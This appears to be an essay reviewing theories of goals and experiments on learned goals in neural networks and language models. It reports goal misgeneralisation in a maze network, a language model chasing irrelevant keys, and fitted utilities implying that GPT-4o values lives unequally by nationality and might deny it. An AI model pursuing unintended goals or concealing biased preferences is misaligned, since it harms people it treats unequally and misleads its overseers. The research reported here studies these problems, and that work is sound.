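1. To list a system's possible goals, an observer has to list the features of the world that could matter to it.
2. What matters to an organism depends on what it can do with things, including its own parts.
3. Organisms come to do things that nobody could have deduced from what they did before.
4. So no list of an organism's possible goals drawn up in advance is complete.

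Kauffman and Roli add that without a complete list of possibilities we can't assign probabilities to them or estimate how wrong a prediction is likely to be. Even a very large set of possibilities can be specified in advance if we know what its members are made of. There are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins with 200 amino acids, far more than the universe could ever make, but we can describe each one as a string of 200 letters drawn from a known set of 20. We have no similar alphabet for describing every possible use.

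They also conclude that neither set theory nor any mathematics built on it applies to newly emerging uses. One of their reasons is that two sets are identical only if they have the same members, and nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. This doesn't follow, because no general procedure can decide whether two computer programs accept the same inputs, yet each program accepts a definite set. *A third transition in science?*, which repeats the screwdriver example, describes the argument as a conceptual demonstration and not a mathematical proof. The claim that people can't foresee all the uses is much more plausible than the claim that the uses don't form a set.

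### Deciding what is relevant

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) defends the first two premises by examining *relevance realisation*, the process by which an organism picks out what matters in its situation. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can capture this process completely. For example, a mouse looking for cheese might be able to consider 20 features of a room, such as the light, the smells and the position of a cat. To choose the best features to consider, it would have to search through 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. To keep that search manageable, it would first need to know which combinations were worth considering, which would take another search. Jaeger and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list the 20 features, because the features that matter in different situations have no property in common.

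On this view, an organism's goals, its possible actions and its *affordances* (the opportunities and obstacles in its surroundings) all change together. A bacterium may meet a nutrient and a toxin in the same place. What it does there changes what it meets next, which can change what it pursues. An observer therefore can't finish listing the goals, actions or affordances before starting on the other two.

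Jaeger and colleagues also rely on a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Rosen called a system *complex* if the parts that carry out production in it, such as enzymes, produce one another, and he argued that no algorithmic model can capture such a system completely. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a simulation can approximate an organism. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory of relevance realisation into computational principles for organising large amounts of information, which is compatible with their claim as long as those principles don't capture relevance realisation completely. But even if Rosen was right about organisms, someone might still be able to list their goals, just as a spectator who can't predict a chess player's moves may still know that the player wants to win.

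López-Díaz and Gershenson make a more limited claim. They call a system open-ended if it can rebuild the variables, sensors, means of action and norms that determine what will matter to it. A bacterium that becomes more sensitive to sugar has only adjusted a setting, but if its descendants acquire a receptor for another chemical, they have a new variable. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that a fixed set of states is useful while the relevant variables, rules and boundaries stay the same. A list of goals could therefore be adequate for a bacterium during an hour of swimming, but not for its lineage over a million years of evolution.

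### Too many outcomes to score

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a complete and realistic utility function is "physically uncomputable". A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate all these possibilities, even if it used every particle in the universe.

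Nobody can score this many outcomes one at a time, but a scoring rule may still be easy to write down. A complete utility function for chess gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Shannon needed the more complicated f(P) only because his program couldn't search to the end of the game.

Heylighen's point about interacting criteria is stronger. He imagines a buyer who judges products by 24 criteria, such as price, safety and sustainability. If a product either meets or fails each criterion and the criteria contribute independently, 24 weights are enough to define a function that scores products. If every combination can matter in its own way, the function needs 2²⁴, or about 17 million, separate values. In practice the buyer could always think of more criteria. Heylighen believes that organisms manage without a single function because evolution has given them many local mechanisms,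 such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry. His argument is about limited resources. A complete list of values might exist, but in his view nobody could write it out or use it.

### Goals as programs

The best reply to these arguments is that a complete list of goals already exists. The Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every goal that can be written as a computer program. One such program takes a video and returns 1 if the video shows somebody spearing a fish with a screwdriver. As a string of symbols, this program was on the list before anybody made a screwdriver. The observer doesn't need to have thought of it, because its probability will rise if the evidence favours it. This also stops the regress about relevance, since the observer considers every computable goal instead of first choosing the relevant ones.

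Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) show in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* that programs can represent some unusual human goals. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, and translated 98 of the games into programs. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. For example, a program might count how many times the player threw a ball from the rug into the bin. People often reused the same structures in their games. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 structures appeared only once.

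Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games. It learned to distinguish the human games from randomly damaged versions, and searched for new programs that scored well by the same standard. In a test with 100 raters, generated games that shared the broad features of some human game got ratings that didn't differ significantly from those of human games. Generated games with combinations of features that no participant had used scored about 1.4 points lower than human games on a five-point scale of human likeness. So the language can represent goals that no participant thought of, but the model was less good at identifying which of these a person might have.

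The researchers started from an existing planning language and had to extend it because some of the games contained elements it couldn't express. They expect to have to change it again for other kinds of activity, and don't know how to write a goal such as doing well in school. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) has a similar restriction, because it uses a language model to translate instructions such as "make the red ball collide with the green object" into reward programs using a given library of patterns. Any language small enough to be practical leaves some goals out. The list of all programs includes every computable goal, but nobody can calculate exactly with the Solomonoff prior over that list.

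### When the observable quantities change

A program can only score what its input records. Suppose an observer records only how much sugar surrounds a bacterium, and the bacterium's descendants evolve a receptor for a toxin. Two places with the same amount of sugar look identical in the record, even if only one contains the toxin. Any program that reads only this record must give both places the same score, so no such program, however long, can represent a preference for the safe one.

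The observer can add the toxin to the record, and the list of all programs then includes the missing goal. If the record had included the position of every molecule from the start, nothing would have been missing, because the receptor and the toxin are both arrangements of molecules. Kauffman and Roli consider a similar objection, based on Laplace's imaginary intellect that knows the position of everything. They answer that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility" and that people can't know in advance which functional features will be relevant. This limits their claim to what people can know. The list of all programs covers cases where an organism finds a new use for something already on record, but when the organism starts responding to something that isn't on record, the list is complete only for an observer who already records everything.

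Changing the variables also raises the question of what happens to the old goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc's method looks for translations between the two models that let each reproduce the other's predictions as accurately as possible. The agent then scores each new place by the average utility of the old places it translates into.

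| Place in the new model | Translates into | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old place 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old place 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old place 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old place 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old place 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation keeps the first goal intact, but the last column shows that it can blur a different goal. The method needs the agent's possible sensations and movements to stay the same, because they are what the two models have in common. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the sensors are replaced, as with the bacterium that has a new receptor.

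### Deriving the states from the goal

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) take an intermediate position in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They let the goal determine which states an agent distinguishes, rather than listing the states first and then defining goals over them. Someone walking to a park may have six routes. If their only goal is to get there, all six are equivalent and form a single state. If they also want coffee and only some routes pass the café, the routes form two states.

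In the formal version, an *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal g is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. Two distributions A and B are equivalent, written A ~ B, if each is at least as good as the other. A *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, "end", is a class of equivalent distributions. The full set of states is

S_g = Δ(H) / ~,

where Δ(H) contains all probability distributions over finite experiences, and the slash means that equivalent ones are grouped together.

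Amir and colleagues give the example of an animal that takes 30 random steps along a line from position 0. It wants to end up between 1 and 3, where there is food, and not between −3 and −1, where it gets a puff of air. It can notice only differences in probability of at least 0.1. If its steps have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it ends in each region with probability 0.14, and because the two probabilities are equal, this policy belongs to the neutral state. If it drifts right by 1/15 per step and halves the standard deviation, it ends at the food with probability 0.29 and at the air puff with probability 0.10. That difference is large enough to notice, so this policy belongs to the "food" state. The animal needs only the neutral, "food" and "air puff" states.

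The fixed boundaries between these states matter because Amir and colleagues' general definition doesn't divide distributions into separate classes. Under that definition, two distributions are equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a chance of 0.50 is equivalent to 0.58, and 0.58 to 0.66, but 0.50 is not equivalent to 0.66.

Amir and colleagues review evidence mainly from neuroscience. Some cells in the hippocampus, which represents an animal's location, preferentially represent goal locations. Grid cells in a neighbouring region, once thought to provide a fixed map, adapt to the animal's current goal. These findings suggest that goals influence how brains represent the world, but they don't show that goals determine the whole representation, since a brain with a separate map and reward system could also adjust the map to the task.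 Amir and colleagues' more distinctive prediction is that a brain will represent the motivational side of two experiences differently only if it prefers one of them. They describe their predictions about the brain as speculative.

Their approach can draw new distinctions without a new list of states, and it offers a way to choose between goals. An agent should favour goals whose states it can reach through a series of limited changes to its policy. At the start of a chess game, controlling the centre is a more useful goal than checkmate, because few players can plan that far ahead. If a state is out of reach, an algorithm adds an intermediate one and revises the goal to match. But the possible observations and actions stay fixed. The walker can start to care about coffee only if the possible experiences already differ in whether they include a café.

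### What would count as evidence

An experimenter could test whether a list of goals has become incomplete. Suppose a bacterium repeatedly chooses between two chambers and picks the one with more sugar 90% of the time. Its maximum entropy goal-directedness for sugar is 0.37 nats. Its descendants acquire a toxin receptor and pick the chamber without toxin 90% of the time, whichever has more sugar. If the toxin is equally likely to be in either chamber, their score for any utility based on sugar alone is 0. Adding the toxin as a target variable brings the score back to 0.37.

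This differs from a change of setting. If the descendants had only come to dislike sugar, refitting the sugar goal would also restore the score, with the sign of β reversed.

The experimenter would also have to expose the original bacteria to the toxin. If those bacteria already avoided it, avoiding the toxin is an old goal of the lineage that the observer had missed.

A simulated chemistry would make such controls easier. The experimenter could find the goals that best predict how a network recovers from disturbances, then run the network until a new component appears. If only a goal that included the new component now predicted the recovery, the original list of goals would have failed as critics expect. Adding the component to a copy of the original network would show whether it affects recovery there too.

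In a simulation, the programmer's rules would already determine every component that could form, so a complete list would exist in principle even if nobody had written it out. A simulation could therefore show that a particular list failed, but not that every list must fail.

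## What trained neural networks show about learned goals

Researchers have as much control over a neural network as over a simulated chemistry. They can run it thousands of times and read or change any number inside it. They also know which objective they trained it on, so they can check whether the network pursues that objective or something else.

### The training objective and the trained network

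A neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, or *weights*, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve the network's score on an objective function. For most of a language model's training, the score depends on how much probability the model assigns to the next word of existing texts. The objective function is part of the training program, and engineers usually run the finished network without it. A trained network can therefore choose its outputs without calculating the score that shaped it, whereas Shannon's chess program has to calculate f(P) to choose a move.

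Different goals can earn the same reward in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes, rewarding it for reaching cheese that was always in the top right corner. Heading for the corner therefore earned the same reward as heading for the cheese. When the researchers moved the cheese, the network often went to the corner anyway. They called this *goal misgeneralisation* because the network had kept its skill at solving mazes but used it for a goal nobody had intended.

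Reaching the corner is an emergent goal, since the reward function didn't specify it. Defining goals by how well they predict behaviour works well here, because a utility function for reaching the corner predicts the network's path better than one for reaching cheese. Under the causal proposal, we would instead find an agent only in the training process, with the reward as its goal.

### Probing weights and activations

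Researchers can also look for a goal inside the network. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's weights or *activations*, the intermediate values that the network calculates while processing an input. A successful probe shows that the weights or activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness itself. They assumed that a system is more likely to be goal-directed if its training rewarded only a few states, because it then has to look further ahead. They first trained a classifier to distinguish optimal policies from random ones in random environments with ten states and four actions. The best clue was that optimal policies stayed in the same state less often. They also kept more other states within reach.

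They then trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others from only one random token per text. A probe trained on activations from these copies also worked on copies trained on a second set of problems. It rated the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by those that had learned from ten tokens and then those that had learned from all of them.

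This ranking probably has nothing to do with goals. Averaged over many texts, the loss on one random token is about the same as the loss on all tokens, so the copies had nearly the same objective and differed mainly in how noisy their training signal was. Xu and Rivera accept that the probe may be detecting quirks of the training process. In another test, they changed 70 to 80 actions in policies for a simulated taxi so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The policies' goal-directedness ratings should have fallen but stayed about the same.

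Rajcic and Søgaard used raw weights instead. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved telling two groups of points apart. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned, and both kinds did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no unique signature in the weights, because networks can implement the same goal in many ways.

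The networks were linear, so it is easy to show how different weights can produce the same behavior. Multiplying an input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by 3 and then by 2, or by −2 and then by −3. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the output unchanged, and ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways. A probe that looks for a fixed pattern in the weights will therefore work poorly. The weights must still contain the information about which task a network learned, because they determine everything it does. Running each network on a few points from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned.

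Researchers usually train an activation probe on many inputs to a single network, where each unit keeps its place from one input to the next, so chance performance on raw weights is weak evidence about activations. The result does suggest that a probe built for one network may fail on another trained separately. Xu and Rivera avoided this problem by starting all their copies from the same model.

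Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in mice, which found brain cells that track an animal's progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A probe for the goal's location could miss the goal in a system that works this way.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines probes with a study of an agent's behaviour. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with published weights. It moved through a grid one square at a time, and its prompt included a map of the whole grid and an instruction to reach a goal square. Because the prompt stated the goal, the experiment mainly tests whether these methods can recover a goal that is already known.

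The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes with only one route between any two squares. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each. It chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model reached the target from many starting points, which fits the attractor proposal. Moving one symbol on the map gave it a new destination, so it was also easy to retarget.

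In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A utility function that rewards only the goal square would leave out the key's influence.

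GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move. The researchers recorded its activations just before and just after this reasoning. They trained a probe on the activations to predict whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, and drew a map from its predictions. On 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe got 75.7% of squares right and a linear one 39.1%. The non-linear probe usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was worse at finding walls. The map's overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

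The researchers then tested whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. The last column shows how many of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Best moves on the real grid | Best moves on the decoded map | Errors that the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No errors |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
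| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

These results give some support to the view that goals and beliefs are two halves of one interpretation. Many of the model's errors would be reasonable for a system with a slightly wrong picture of the grid. But in an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even a bad map makes many moves look right. To show that the decoded maps explain the errors, one would have to compare them with equally inaccurate maps that didn't come from the model.

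A bigger problem is that the model's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5% on average). If the map captured everything the model represented about the grid, we would expect the moves to fit the map better. The researchers suggest that they lost information by reducing a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the moves fit the decoded maps better than the real grid. However, some of this improvement is automatic, since allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct.

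Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because a path often continues in the same direction for several squares.

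Finally, the researchers took activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original runs. Copying a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers copied all the layers at once, either where the model processed the map or just before it gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed from the map is close to showing it a different map. The probes found information about the goal, but the experiment didn't show that this information drives the model's behaviour.

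### Changing where a network goes

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, had more success with a smaller network. They found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked where the cheese was in a maze. They could steer the network towards a different goal by changing just one activation, or by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to many of them. They concluded that the network had several context-dependent goals and stored information about them in more than one place.

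This is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the activations affect behaviour. It still doesn't show whether they represent a goal or a belief. If a channel tracks the cheese, changing it might make the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else while still pursuing the same goal. To show that an edit changed the goal, an experimenter could check that the network went somewhere new while its other activations still recorded the cheese's true position.

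*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about a goal and keep it stable. The maze network seems to store goal information better than it keeps that information stable, since changing one activation could redirect the network. Krakovna and Kumar suspected a similar conflict in the Game of Life.

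### Utilities from forced choices

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each pair, the model had to pick the outcome it preferred. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. They treated utilities as slightly random, so that

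P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one with probability 0.84.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Probes could also predict an outcome's utility from activations, and were more accurate in larger models. When questions were open-ended, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

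This result is more informative than the trivial claim that every policy maximises some utility function. The 124,750 pairs of outcomes allow about 10³⁷⁵⁵³ patterns of choice, but only about 10¹¹³⁴ of them come from a consistent ranking, so even a rough fit to a ranking is a very specific pattern of behaviour. The result also supports defining goals by prediction, since the fitted utilities predict choices that were not used in the fitting.

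Some of the preferences were probably unintended. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly.

### Seven versions of the same statement

Other researchers have questioned how stable these preferences are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the fitted preferences survived translation into seven languages and changes to phrasing, capitalisation and option labels, but argues that they change with the context in which people use the model. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) finds that asking moral questions in several ways reveals inconsistencies that a single wording would hide.

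In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and wrote seven versions of each, with outcomes ranging from least to most desirable. For example, the versions of a statement about an endangered species might range from slightly slowing its decline to restoring it completely. They had models choose between every version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

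Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. But when models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model might therefore choose version 5 over version 4 and version 4 over some other statement, but choose that other statement over version 5.

Coherence did not clearly increase with model size. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%, from smallest to largest. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%.

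These scores are hard to compare because a flat curve also counts as never falling. A model that always chose the ladder's statement, however good the version, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was nearly flat and it had the smallest share of curves with a significant trend, 58%. Reasoning also reduced that share for all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models responding less to the differences between versions.

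The two sets of results are compatible. Three outcomes picked from a varied list usually differ a lot in value, so a model can rank them consistently with only a rough sense of what is better. The seven versions are much closer in value, and a single dip makes a curve fail. Fitted utilities seem to describe broad preferences well but to be unreliable for fine distinctions. This is a problem for using them to predict how a model will weigh small differences in a new situation.

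### Whether preferences affect effort

A model may show a preference only when asked about it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes that match their stated preferences. The utilities they fitted for seven language models predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome the model ranked high and the other with an outcome it ranked low. Other language models judged the work without being shown which outcome had been promised.

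| What differed between the prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models did no better work when promised outcomes they preferred, though they could have, since a direct appeal improved the results. This counts against treating the fitted utilities as goals under the causal proposal, which requires a system to change its policy when its actions would have different consequences. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, but they did produce worse work when the promised outcome was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect could be a learned response to harmful content rather than an attempt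 to prevent the outcome.

A model can also perform poorly because it lacks ability, and Tom Everitt and colleagues' method takes this into account. If tests of the separate steps suggest that a model could solve 80% of a set of problems, but it solves only 60%, the gap needs an explanation other than lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues found that their measure generalises across tasks.

### Consistent and random errors

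A system with a wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether the errors of AI models look like a coherent goal or like noise. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. The error is the bias squared plus the variance. For example, if a room should be at 20 °C but is always at 23 °C, the error is 3² + 0 = 9. If a second room is at 17 °C half the time and 23 °C the other half, the error is 0 + 9 = 9. The first room behaves as if its goal were 23 °C, while the second is just unreliable. Hägele and colleagues measured *error-incoherence*, the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first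 room and 1 for the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this rise, because longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but as random or more so on the hardest questions.

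In a simpler experiment, networks of different sizes were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably. Under the attractor proposal, having a goal depends on correcting disturbances along the way, and these networks were poor at that. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

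Random errors are evidence against a consistent wrong goal, but they don't show that a system has no goal. A chess player who always tries to win may still blunder in a different way each time. The method also needs a known right answer, so it can't measure bias towards a goal nobody has thought of. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose training objectives they considered well specified, and they warn that bias could account for most of the error where the objective is wrong. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, and more capable models may behave differently.

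### Whether language models have goals of their own

Heylighen argues that language models have no goals of their own. He calls them *allopoietic*, because they produce something other than themselves, and *allotelic*, because they get their goals from their users. An organism must keep acting to stay alive, and its values come from this need. A language model does nothing between prompts and would not act to restore power to its data centre. Heylighen accepts that models acquire preferences from human texts and feedback, but he distinguishes these from the inherent values of living things.

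Some of the evidence fits this view. GPT-OSS-20B got its main goal from its prompt, and Zhou and Ackerman's models did not work harder for the outcomes they preferred. But trained networks also pursue things that neither come from the user nor serve the user's goal. GPT-OSS-20B collected useless keys without being asked to, and the maze network was never rewarded for reaching the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Heylighen could call these acquired tendencies, but they still affected what the systems did.

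Heylighen also argues that a language model's values can't be reduced to a single utility function, because models learn from people with many different values and respond to the context of each conversation. The evidence is mixed, since fitted utilities predict broad choices well but small changes in the options often expose inconsistencies.

He explains that a model will almost certainly continue "Killing innocent people is" with a moral condemnation, because that is what people usually write. The probabilistic proposal, which treats likely states as preferred ones, might count this as a preference. However, the same model can write a convincing speech for a murderer in a novel. The fact that a model is likely to produce some words is therefore not enough to show that it prefers what they describe.

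The strength of Heylighen's conclusion depends on what counts as a goal. Under the organisational proposal, a system that doesn't maintain itself has no goals of its own, so present language models have none, however they behave. Under the predictive proposal, heading for the corner can be a goal even though the network would last just as well without reaching it. Heylighen shows that language models lack the source of goals that living things have, but training can be another source. He doesn't rule out artificial systems with inherent goals, and suggests simulating the evolution of self-producing networks to study how such goals could arise.
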